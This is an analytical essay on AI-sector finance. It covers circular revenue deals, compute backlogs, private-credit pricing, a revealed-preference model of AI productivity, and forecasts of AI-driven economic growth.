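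Shareholders might settle for less, such as a return to last year's free cash flow of $209 billion. With spending unchanged, the four companies would need $147 billion more cash to get there, or about $245 billion more AI revenue. But Fitzgerald expects them to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. In that case, AI revenue would have to rise within a single year to about $860 billion, nearly five times this year's figure, unless their older businesses bring in more cash.

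If revenue falls short, one group of shareholders has to lose. Catalyst argues that the cloud providers can repair their returns only by slowing their spending, which would destroy the chipmakers' profits. Memory makers' profits can disappear quickly when revenue falls. The operating margin of SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, fell from 16% to minus 24% between its 2022 and 2023 financial years, when its revenue fell by about 27%. Its margin is now 53%, so it could fall further than it did then.

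As long as spending rises, the conflict does not show up in the companies' accounts. If a cloud provider buys a chip from Nvidia for $100, Nvidia reports $56 of profit at once, while the cloud provider reports a cost of $20 a year for five years. Even if no customer pays to use the chip, the two companies together show a profit of $36 in the first year, followed by a loss of $20 in each of the next four. The industry's combined profits in a boom year therefore include money that the cloud providers' customers have not yet paid.

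Cloud providers can also shift the cost of building to others. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will fund more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion that cloud providers need for computing from 2025 to 2028. A cloud provider that rents a data centre instead of buying it reports better cash flow at first, and Nvidia still sells the chips. Shareholders in both companies can appear to be right for a while even if customers spend no more, but the cloud provider has to pay the rent in later years.

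### Several winners in one race

Wilson and Chang of Goldman Sachs warned that investors could overpay by adding up the hopes of every company. Economists call this the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what could be true of any one member of a group could be true of all at once. Suppose three labs compete for a market that only one can win, and the winner will be worth $2 trillion. If the investors in each lab think it has a 60% chance, each lab sells for $1.2 trillion, ignoring the time until the race ends, and the three together sell for $3.6 trillion. Each price looks plausible on its own, but the chances add up to 180%, so investors as a group have overpaid by $1.6 trillion.

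A growing market may have room for several winners. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48% in the third quarter while Google's more than doubled, so neither had to shrink for the other to grow. Among the labs, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, based on the customer retention figure that Rijo gives. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, which is small for a company supposedly fighting to survive. Damodaran's 2015 test of online advertising is a reason not to rule out several winners, since Facebook reached the revenue needed to justify its share price two years early.

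Even so, the labs' valuations leave little room for other companies that build models, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX. The table's $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and OpenAI is in the middle of the $1.2–1.8 trillion of uses that Bain can identify for the whole industry in 2031. Demand could grow well past Bain's estimate over the following five years, but some customers already find the bills too high. Continuum Economics' *AI Boom and Bust* cites Walmart and Uber as examples of large companies that have cut back their AI plans because of rising costs.

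Firms in a race can also invest too much even when each one calculates correctly. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed this in 1980 for patent races, in work that includes *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*. A firm deciding whether to join considers its own chance of winning, but most of that chance is taken from the firms already in the race, and only a little comes from making it more likely that anyone succeeds.

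Suppose, using invented figures, that a prize is worth $1 trillion. Each firm must spend $200 billion to compete and then has an independent 50% chance of success. If several succeed, one of them is chosen at random to win the prize.

| Firms in the race | Chance that someone succeeds | What the last firm adds to the industry's expected prize | What the last firm expects for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
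| 1 | 50% | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| 2 | 75% | $250 billion | $375 billion |
| 3 | 87.5% | $125 billion | $292 billion |
| 4 | 93.8% | $63 billion | $234 billion |
| 5 | 96.9% | $31 billion | $194 billion |

The industry's expected profit is highest with two firms, because a third adds only $125 billion to the expected prize and costs $200 billion. But the third and fourth firms each still expect to gain, so they enter, while a fifth would not. Four firms spend $800 billion for an expected prize of $938 billion, whereas two would spend $400 billion for $750 billion. Competition therefore cuts the industry's expected profit from $350 billion to $138 billion.

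This applies best to training models, because several labs pay to make much the same discoveries. It applies less well to data centres, because other companies can use them after their owner falls behind. SpaceX, which now owns the lab xAI, agreed between May and October to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, so a company with a weaker model is earning rent from a rival. The race may be good for society even when it is bad for shareholders, because customers benefit from faster progress without paying for all of it.

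### Money that comes back as sales

Circular revenue is revenue from a customer that pays with money it received as an investment from the seller or another AI company. Cloud providers and chipmakers have made many such investments, often announcing the customer's purchase at the same time. *Anthropic IPO Preview* and Forlini list the Anthropic deals, and Catalyst lists the OpenAI deals.

| Investor | Money for the lab | What the lab agreed to buy |
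|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $13 billion for OpenAI, partly as credits for its own cloud | $250 billion of computing from Microsoft |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion for Anthropic | $30 billion of computing from Microsoft at signing, now at least $44.9 billion |
| Amazon | $5 billion for Anthropic in April 2026, up to $20 billion more if it meets milestones, and up to $15 billion of financing | at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon |
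| Google | a stake in Anthropic, and up to $20 billion of financing | at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google |

Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, may also provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion of financing. Nvidia's best-known deal is much less firm than its announcement suggested. In late 2025 GamesBeat reported that Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy hundreds of billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips. That December the arrangement was still a non-binding letter of intent, according to Catalyst.

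Catalyst considers circular deals neither fraudulent nor unusual, as long as nobody presents them as proof of demand to attract new outside money. Excluding the value of Google's stake, the suppliers' money in the table totals about $88 billion, enough to pay for about a sixth of the roughly $526 billion of purchases the labs have promised. The rest has to come from customers or from outside investors, whose money isn't circular but isn't end revenue either.

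Removing circular revenue reduces the totals by different amounts in different layers. The equity investments in the table total about $53 billion. If the labs had already spent all of it with the six cloud providers, removing it would cut those companies' AI revenue since 2024 by about a fifth, from $277 billion to $224 billion. Doubling the $53 billion, to allow for Google's stake and any other investments missing from the table, would increase the cut to almost two fifths.

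It matters whether customers or investors ultimately fund the cloud providers' current AI sales. Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter, well above its $9.9 billion computing bill, so it no longer depends on investors to pay for computing. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for OpenAI. Removing all of OpenAI's assumed $50 billion bill lowers the cloud providers' AI revenue to $130 billion. The annual growth needed for balance in five years, with spending up 10% a year, then rises from 62% to 73%. Removing Anthropic's bill as well raises it to 86%, but that excludes revenue that Anthropic's customers already cover.

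The uncertainty is greatest for Nvidia. It has guaranteed loans to startups that buy its chips, and last spring Colette Kress, its finance chief, reportedly raised concerns about how the company chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees (Estrada, 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*). A guarantor pays only if the borrower fails to repay, so Nvidia can record a sale now and discover the cost years later. American regulators are investigating its accounting, though their focus is unclear and an investigation does not prove wrongdoing. On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support". Huang returned as chief executive six days later.

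Smaller AI clouds and other businesses bought 44% of Nvidia's data-centre equipment in the latest quarter, and most of the borrowers are probably in that group. If a fifth of those purchases depended on Nvidia's backing, its data-centre revenue would be about 9% lower without them. In the extreme case that all of them did, it would be 44% lower. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that such support makes the underlying demand for the chips harder to judge.

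### Who stands behind the backlogs

Cloud providers point to their backlogs of signed but undelivered contracts as evidence of future demand. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks signed contracts for AI computing and attributes $730 billion of the total to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, accounts for $71 billion.

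| Supplier | Backlog | From OpenAI | From Anthropic | Share from the two labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $664 billion | $300 billion | none listed | 45% |
| Amazon's cloud | about $578 billion | about $138 billion | $110 billion | 43% |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion | $22.4 billion | none listed | at least 17% |

Oracle's backlog figure comes from *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026), and CoreWeave's comes from *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026). The labs' shares are less certain than the backlogs, because they combine announcements with filings and count some contracts at their maximum value.

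According to its prospectus, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, by Sean's count, even if it never uses the computing capacity. It can withdraw from a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, and it can cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and its suppliers' documents don't make clear whether it can cancel $688 billion of its contracts.

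Goldman Sachs was reassured that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a combined backlog of $1.69 trillion in June, compared with the roughly $1 trillion of revenue they need from 2028 to 2030. But the two labs account for roughly $670 billion of the three companies' contracts, with about $300 billion at Microsoft, $248 billion at Amazon and at least $121 billion at Google. Subtracting those contracts leaves a backlog of about $1.02 trillion, and the three companies would have to deliver nearly all of it within those three years to reach $1 trillion. The subtraction removes a little too much, because Anthropic signed or enlarged some of its contracts after June.

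The labs will remain in business, so it matters how much they can pay. At the end of September, before its share sale, Anthropic held $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owes over the following twelve months. But its commitments total about $900 billion and run for up to two decades. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) compares these commitments with what Anthropic's customers have promised. In June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, and much of its revenue came from customers who can reduce their use or leave at short notice. The clouds' firm contracts therefore depend on customers who have promised very little.

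Adding up commitments can also count the same money twice. AIStockWire leaves $201 billion of data-centre leases out of its total because tenants often resell the space as computing. Anthropic's $900 billion, however, includes about $451 billion of leases that had not begun by the end of September, which is one reason it is larger than AIStockWire's figure for the company.

Share prices already reflect some of this dependence. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion, when investors had expected $70 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell by 8%, Oracle's by 6%, Broadcom's and AMD's by 5% and Nvidia's by 3%. Cape Fear Advisors attribute the $20 billion difference mainly to the way the labs count sales through partners. If so, investors marked down chipmakers and cloud providers partly because of how sales were counted, and learned little about how much customers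 were paying.

### What lenders expect

Lenders also make forecasts, and they can lose as much as shareholders but never gain as much. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a BIS bulletin from January, compares loans to AI companies with other loans in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies. AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and other companies paid 6.1. The loans ran for similar periods, 4.7 and 4.8 years, and lenders took collateral about as often. AI loans were almost twice as large, at $169 million on average, but the difference in rates remained insignificant after the economists allowed for size and other terms.

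If lenders recover half of what a failed company owes, an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest compensates them for an annual failure rate about 0.2 percentage points higher. Lenders were therefore treating AI companies as about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders were paying prices that make sense only if growth is exceptional. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders underestimate the risks or the shareholders overestimate the cash the companies will generate.

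The two prices could both be right. Suppose an ordinary company has a 10% chance of failing and a 90% chance of being worth $1 billion to its shareholders. An AI company has the same chance of failing, an 80% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 10% chance of being worth $20 billion. On average, the ordinary company is worth $0.9 billion and the AI company $2.8 billion. A lender faces the same risk with both, so it charges them the same rate, even though the AI company's shares are worth about three times as much. The comparison is also rough, because private credit goes mostly to small and medium-sized companies, while the most striking share prices belong to giants like Nvidia.

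A data centre can also earn enough to repay its lenders but too little to give its owners the return they expected. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt often pays for 70–80% of data-centre buildings and their power supply. If lenders provide three quarters of the money and require the same 10% return over the same years as the owners, cash can fall a quarter short of what the two groups require together and the lenders will still receive everything they are owed, while the owners get nothing. Bond investors can therefore be calm about a level of revenue that would cause heavy losses for shareholders.

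Lenders face another problem if the loan is shorter than the life of the building. A $100 building that lasts twenty years needs to bring in about $11.75 a year to return 10%, but repaying a $75 loan in five years at 10% interest takes about $19.80 a year. The building's income can't cover that, so the owner needs a new loan when the old one ends, and the new lender will consider AI revenue at that time. Brian Judge, a researcher at Berkeley, makes the general point in *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch* that the repayment dates are fixed while the revenue is uncertain.

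The interest rate on a loan often reflects a guarantor's financial strength more than the prospects of AI. Labs have no public credit rating, and according to Van Nieuwerburgh they in effect rent the cloud providers' creditworthiness to get computing. Judge says Nvidia plays a similar role for the smaller AI clouds, which can then borrow on attractive terms. A low rate on such a loan is evidence about Microsoft's or Nvidia's finances, not about what customers will pay for AI. Lenders have begun to react where the dependence is easier to see. According to Catalyst, the rating agency S&P cited Oracle's exposure to OpenAI when it lowered Oracle's credit rating towards the bottom of investment grade.

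## The productivity gain that the investment reveals

The managers who order data centres also make forecasts, and they can see things that lenders and shareholders cannot, such as how busy their machines are. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, use the managers' spending to estimate how much more productive managers think AI has become. Economists call this way of inferring beliefs from choices revealed preference. The estimate requires one strong assumption, that the companies driving the boom are not collectively destroying value.

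The Wachters ask how much the technology must have improved for so much extra equipment to be worth buying, and use the answer to estimate how much AI will add to the whole economy.

### A sector that can jump

The model divides the American economy into an AI sector, made up of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and a sector containing everything else. Each sector's output depends on its capital and its productivity, a single number for everything that makes the capital useful, including staff and know-how. Capital has diminishing returns, so doubling a sector's capital while its productivity stays the same raises output by only 26%, whereas doubling both doubles output.

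In the AI sector, the last dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year, 15 for the funders' return and 25 for depreciation. A company whose last dollar earns exactly that has no reason to expand unless its productivity rises. If productivity rises by a factor of 2.7, the amount of capital worth owning rises by the same factor. The growth of the capital stock therefore measures how much managers expect productivity to grow. As long as the required return has not changed, its level does not affect this measure. This is an advantage over share prices, where nobody can separate the forecast from the discount rate.

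Of the two sectors, only AI has jumps in productivity, and they are rare. A jump by a factor of 2.7 raises output by 93% at once, because the existing machines become more productive, and by another 39% once the company has built up its capital to match.

### From $2,452 billion to a factor of 2.7

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. The Wachters assume this only replaced equipment that wore out that year. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $226 billion, $381 billion, $755 billion and an estimated $1,090 billion, or $2,452 billion in total.

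Part of that money replaces old equipment and part enlarges the stock. For simplicity, the model puts all of the enlargement in 2024, so the companies must then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Solving for the size of the enlargement gives:

Productivity jump = (I ÷ K₀ + 1 − δ) ÷ (1 + 3δ)

Here I is the four years' spending, K₀ is the starting stock and δ is the yearly depreciation. The numbers above give (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75, or 2.69, so the stock of AI capital grows from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion.

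If productivity had not changed, the last dollar of that larger stock would earn only about 21 cents a year, less than it loses in depreciation, so its owner would lose about 4% a year before paying the funders anything. In this model, cheaper funding could therefore explain some of the spending but not all of it.

The factor changes with the inputs, as the same formula shows:

| Change to the calculation | Productivity jump |
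|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Required return falls from 15% to 10% during the boom | 2.2 |
| Capital loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2 |
| Capital loses a third of its value a year | 3.0 |
| Spending in 2027 is no higher than in 2026 | 2.4 |
| The AI sector includes xAI and the smaller AI clouds | 2.9 |
| Capital grows year by year as the companies spend | 3.5 |

The 15% depreciation rate comes from the Wachters' own appendix, which splits the capital into equipment that lasts five years and buildings that last twenty. They decline to lower the jump to 2.2 because they consider it a real change in technology, not a product of accounting conventions. This reasoning is hard to accept because the formula is their only evidence for the size of the jump. Using 2.2 would lower their estimates of AI's share of the economy by up to a fifth.

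Timing has the opposite effect, because real spending came late and much of the equipment will still be new at the end of 2027. In slides for the paper, Wachter and Wachter put the jump at 3.4 to 5.0 if the catch-up happens at the end of the period.

The 2027 figure accounts for 44% of the total. No company had issued a forecast for that year, so the Wachters estimated it from contracts and leases in company filings. The estimate has held up well. For the four largest companies, the paper's figures add up to $690 billion in 2026 and $985 billion in 2027. Those companies now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027.

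### No further jumps, one or two

The Wachters treat the first jump as something that has already happened. They then allow for another jump of the same size in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50% chance. This gives three scenarios, compared here after 2030:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Added to GDP by AI | AI sector's share of the economy | AI sector's yearly capital spending |
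|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The additions come on top of ordinary growth, which the authors put at about 19% over seven years. Their "transformative" scenario is much milder than transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it.

The probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% are assumptions. The Wachters chose a 50% chance each year because it is the most uncertain value for a yes-or-no event. But 50% is a strong claim about an event that would multiply the productivity of a large industry by 2.7 in a single year. The average addition to GDP across the three scenarios is about 26%, but it would be 16% if the yearly chance were 30%, and about 9% if it were 10%. The size of the later jumps is also an assumption, since the spending reveals only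 the first.

All three scenarios assume that the first jump happened. Even the lowest, the moderate scenario, requires AI-sector output to be about 2.7 times its level before the boom.

The top scenario adds about 8% a year if its 58% total is divided evenly over seven years, or 6.8% a year with compounding. With ordinary growth included, the economy would expand by about 9% a year, far below the 30% that defines explosive growth. Growth would be uneven, however. When the last jump arrives, the AI sector already produces $4 trillion to $5 trillion a year, and the jump nearly doubles that before anyone adds capital. By the paper's parameters, that would add about 15% to the economy in a single year.

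Economists who estimate growth from the work AI can do, rather than from investment, also disagree widely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) have GDP rising 8% by 2030 in their middle scenario, less than half the Wachters' 20%, but growing 15% a year in their extreme one. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. The Wachters give a one in four chance to their top scenario, in which growth averages just under 10% a year.

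The moderate scenario also conflicts with the price of Nvidia's shares. In that scenario the five companies cut their yearly spending to $441 billion after 2030, about 60% less than in 2027. Nvidia's value on 19 November depended on its total revenue in 2036 being about a quarter higher than now. Unless other customers made up for the lost spending, the moderate scenario would leave Nvidia's shareholders badly disappointed. The transformative scenario would suit them, since spending would settle well above the 2026 level.

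### A 4% chance every year

For the years after 2030, the Wachters return to a lower probability of jumps, which they infer from share prices. In May 2026 the large American companies in the S&P 500 index paid yearly dividends equal to 1.06% of their market value. The Wachters estimate that investors want a return of about 8% a year after inflation, made up of 2.7% on inflation-protected government bonds and 5% for the risk of shares. The constant-growth formula subtracts the dividend yield from this return, which implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year for ever.

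A jump raises AI-sector productivity by 169%. A 4% chance of a jump each year therefore gives average growth of about 6.8% a year, which is consistent with share prices. The paper's estimate that long-run growth will approach 7% a year comes from this calculation.

That estimate does not use capital spending. A smaller jump would imply a higher yearly chance, about 5.7% if the jump were 2.2, and the product would still be 7%. The long-run growth rate is the assumed return of 8% minus the dividend yield.

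The dividend yield understates what shareholders receive, because companies also return cash by buying back shares. If a company pays the same total dividend every year but buys back 2% of its shares each year, its dividend per share grows by about 2% a year even though the company has not grown. The Wachters want the growth of companies' total cash flow, so they should count buybacks, minus money raised by issuing shares.

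The calculation also treats the growth of the whole market as the AI sector's growth, although the index includes banks, drug companies and supermarkets. If these grow at an ordinary rate, AI companies must grow faster than 7% to bring the average up to 7%. The table shows how both corrections change the result, using the Wachters' 8% return and 2.5% ordinary growth rate. The size of net buybacks is an illustrative assumption.

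| Assumption | AI-sector growth | Yearly chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| The Wachters' calculation | 6.9% | 4.1% |
| Net buybacks add 1.5% of market value to payouts | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| AI is half of the market's value | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Both of these changes | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| AI is a third of the market's value, no buybacks | 15.8% | No finite price |

In the last row, the AI sector grows faster than the 15% a year at which the Wachters discount its profits, so the formula breaks down. The two corrections partly cancel out, and an answer near 4% may be about right, but the method can't establish that. The method also assumes that all growth in the AI sector comes from jumps. If AI companies grew by 2.5% in years without a jump, jumps would have to explain only 4.4 of the original 6.9 percentage points, and the chance of a jump would fall to 2.6%.

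A more serious problem with this step is that it conflicts with a later part of the same paper. To work out what jumps do to interest rates, the Wachters use a model in which the value of all future consumption is always 49.5 times this year's consumption. When growth rises in that model, the return investors require rises by the same amount, so the two effects on the price cancel. The equivalent of the dividend yield is 2% whether the economy grows by 2% a year or 7%. Nobody could infer growth from share prices in such an economy, yet the 4% depends on holding the required return at 8% and inferring growth from the price.

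The 7% applies to the AI sector and would apply to the whole economy only once AI made up nearly all of it, so it would take a long time to show up in GDP. The Wachters simulated 10,000 paths from 2030 to 2050. When the simulation starts from the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, or about one percentage point of growth a year. In 44% of the paths no further jump occurs, and a few paths with several jumps pull up the average. The Wachters present their figures for horizons beyond 2060 as illustrations of the model, not forecasts.

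### Output in the model and revenue in the accounts

The model's AI sector should produce much more than it did in 2022, and AI revenue is a rough test of whether it will. Each dollar of AI capital has to earn its owners 40 cents a year. The Wachters assume that owners receive a third of output and that staff and other contributors receive the rest, so each dollar of capital must produce $1.20 a year. The $620 billion of capital in 2022 therefore produced $744 billion a year. The slides round this to $720 billion, while one passage of the paper uses $870 billion, which does not fit the paper's other numbers. After the jump, output should be about $2 trillion a year, an increase of $1.26 trillion.

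The size of the increase does not depend on how much of the companies' 2022 spending was for AI. If half of it went on warehouses and offices, and the companies have spent the same amount on those every year since, the starting stock of AI capital halves and the jump rises to 4.4. The extra AI capital is still about $1,050 billion and must still bring in $1.26 trillion.

Customers outside the industry currently pay about $180–205 billion a year for AI, about a sixth of that. In the model, AI capital is fully in place by the end of 2027, which would leave a little over a year for revenue to grow six- or sevenfold. Jessica Wachter allows until 2030, which would require revenue to grow by about 60% a year for four years.

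Some AI products have grown much faster than that. Microsoft's AI revenue reached a run rate of $37 billion by spring 2026, up 123% from a year earlier. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to more than $44 billion, according to a May summary by the blog bayesiansapien (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Some of the extra output will also never be labeled as AI.

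The revenue target may be too high. In the worked example, $740 billion of spending needed $253 billion of revenue a year, or 34 cents for each dollar. The Wachters' model requires $1.20, partly because it assumes that capital loses value faster and must earn a higher return. It also gives the owners of capital only a third of revenue, compared with 60% in the worked example. A third is a usual figure for a whole economy, but a company that rents out computing spends much more on machines than on people. If the owners' share is 60%, the productivity jump stays at 2.7, but the extra output falls to about $700 billion a year. AI then adds about 3% to GDP in the moderate scenario instead of 5%, and revenue has to grow less than fourfold.

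### Belief and fact

The Wachters say that the 2.7 measures what managers believe. If managers are wrong, as they were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, customers will refuse to pay for more AI and the companies will lose money on what they have built. The Wachters write that the buildout would then be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". The slides call the 2.7 an upper bound on the true gain if managers are too optimistic. They also call it a lower bound on what managers believe, because a company that expects more than an adequate return must believe the gain is even larger.

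Outside observers have drawn opposite conclusions about the spending from much the same numbers. bayesiansapien reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis considers it justified by demand, while the AI critic Gary Marcus calls it a historic misallocation. Before the Wachters' paper appeared, Storm (2026) argued in *Russell's Teapot* that AI's net effect on productivity would be disappointing and that the boom could not last.

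Official statistics do not yet show the gain. Luck finds in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that slower growth in labour input can account for all of the recent pickup in American productivity, leaving a slightly negative contribution from technology. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that heavy investment typically precedes measurable gains from technologies that the whole economy uses.

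That kind of delay is harder to fit into the Wachters' model than their slides suggest. In the model, the first jump happened before 2024 and immediately raised AI-sector output by 93%, or about $700 billion a year (nearly 3% of GDP). Only the rest of the increase had to wait for new data centres. The evidence fits better if managers are building for a jump they expect than if they are catching up with one that has already happened. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) likewise describes the spending as a bet that AI productivity will roughly triple within a few years.

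The companies might also have overbuilt because each expects to win the same customers. To allow for this, the Wachters repeat the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor.

| Company | Spending in 2022 | Spending from 2024 to 2027 | Productivity jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 |
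| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 |

Even Amazon's managers are spending as if productivity had doubled. But the differences between the companies are weak evidence of how much each believes in AI. Amazon's figure is low partly because its spending in 2022 included warehouses, and Oracle's is high because it had hardly begun to build. A company that expected to take customers from its rivals could also triple its capital without any improvement in the technology, and the formula would count that as a productivity gain. It would do the same for defensive spending, which only prevents losses.

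Jessica Wachter answered some of the criticism in June, in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026). She thought people on the social network X had missed that the paper's 2.7 applies only to AI capital. The first jump would add about as much to the whole economy's annual growth as the computer boom of the 1990s did. She agreed that the estimates are too low because they leave out other industries' gains from cheaper AI. In the model, AI companies keep the gains and, as she put it, "we all just pay them money".

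When asked for evidence that investments generally earn the returns that would justify them, she said this was an assumption. She defended it by noting that the largest American companies had allocated their capital quite successfully over the past 20 years. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, replied that these companies had grown largely by buying competitors, and that Meta's own large projects had mostly failed. Looking only at today's largest companies also biases the record in her favour, because companies that invested badly are no longer among them. She thought it rare, though not unprecedented, for such large companies to triple their productivity, and said she should still collect data on it.

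An audience member pointed out that spending could also mislead if managers expect the government to rescue them, because they would then invest even when they doubt that productivity will rise enough. Wachter said that the model leaves this out and that a rescue would be "ridiculous". Readers who disagree with her other assumptions can change them in the *AI transition calculator*, a spreadsheet the Wachters have published.

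## How implied revenue compares with forecasts of explosive growth

Investors and builders are counting on trillions of dollars of yearly AI revenue within about ten years. Whether that forecast is high or low depends on how much AI adds to the world economy, and estimates of that amount differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### What forecasters expect AI to add

World output is about $120 trillion a year (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*). If, without AI, output grew by 3% and prices rose by 2% a year, output would reach about $197 trillion in 2036. The table compares each forecast with that figure. It assumes any faster growth begins now and lasts ten years, and applies American estimates to the whole world.

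| Forecast | Added to world output in 2036 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, productivity gain | 0.7% | $1.4 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs's economists | 15% | $29 trillion |
| Musk, AI without robots | 20–30% | $39–59 trillion |
| Amodei, growth of 10–20% a year | 93–361% | $183–709 trillion |
| Explosive growth, 30% a year | 926% | $1,820 trillion |

The economist Daron Acemoglu got the lowest figure in 2024 by multiplying three estimates: the share of the economy's work that AI can help with (about 20%), the share of that work on which companies will find AI worth using within ten years (about 23%), and the amount by which AI makes that work cheaper (about 15%). The 15% comes from saving 27% of wages, which are a little over half of the cost. The result is a productivity gain of 0.7%. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), total output would rise by somewhat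 more, because companies would also invest more, but by less than 2%. Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of language models from 2023 and earlier. Better models would raise the 23% and the 15%, and doubling both would quadruple the productivity gain to 2.8%.

Banks and consultancies expect much more. Goldman's 15% is close to the McKinsey Global Institute's 2018 forecast of a 16% net gain by 2030, cited in *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2023). Four years before 2030, official statistics show no clear gain.

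Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has made inconsistent forecasts of American economic growth. In December 2025 he predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and thought triple-digit growth, which would at least double the economy every year, was possible in about five years, ForkLog reported. By September 2026 he expected AI to raise growth from about 2% to about 4% in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). The Federal Reserve's median forecast for 2027 is lower still, at 2.4%, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026).

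The 20–30% in the table comes from Musk's speech to a G20 meeting, where he put the gain at $20–30 trillion a year but gave no date (杨, in *马斯克：AI或令全球经济增长20%-30%*). He thought AI and robots together could make the world economy grow more than tenfold, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI+機械人丨馬斯克料全球經濟增長逾10倍*. If that took ten years, it would be close to explosive growth.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". The headline of *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) equates its brainpower to that of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had a roughly even chance of arriving within one to three years and at least a 95% chance within ten. He thought the economy might then grow by 10–20% a year, well short of explosive growth.

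The case for explosive growth is that companies can build AI workers the way they build machines. Ordinarily, a company that keeps buying machines runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less output. If AI can do the operators' work, the company can add machines and workers together, and how fast output grows then depends on how much owners reinvest. Suppose, with invented figures, that each dollar of machines and AI workers produces 70 cents a year, owners reinvest 60% of that, and 10% of the stock wears out each year. The stock and output then both grow by 42% minus 10%, or 32% a year.

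Davidson adds a second loop, in which more output pays for more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output further. According to Andersson Lipcsey, he gave explosive growth a 10% chance by 2100 and human-level AI a better than 30% chance of arriving in time for it. Together these imply about a one in three chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs. They judged most unlikely to be decisive, but did not think anyone should be highly confident of explosive growth.

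*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming much more capable than people at about the end of that year, followed by an industrial boom. AI researchers as a group have expected slower progress. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median forecast was a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could automate every occupation by 2116. These two abilities are nearly identical, so the 69-year gap shows that the answers depended heavily on the wording. The survey is also now three years old.

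### Implied revenue as a share of world output

This table puts the revenue that spending and share prices presuppose beside what customers pay now and what two companies claim they could sell.

| Source of the figure | Yearly revenue | Year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers pay now | $0.18–0.2 trillion | 2026 | 0.15–0.17% |
| AI pays for its own construction, spending flat | $2.1 trillion | 2031 | 1.4% |
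| AI pays for its own construction, spending up 20% a year | $5.1 trillion | 2031 | 3.3% |
| Bain's required revenue | $6 trillion | 2031 | 3.9% |
| Share prices of the three layers | $2.7–3.5 trillion | 2036 | 1.4–1.8% |
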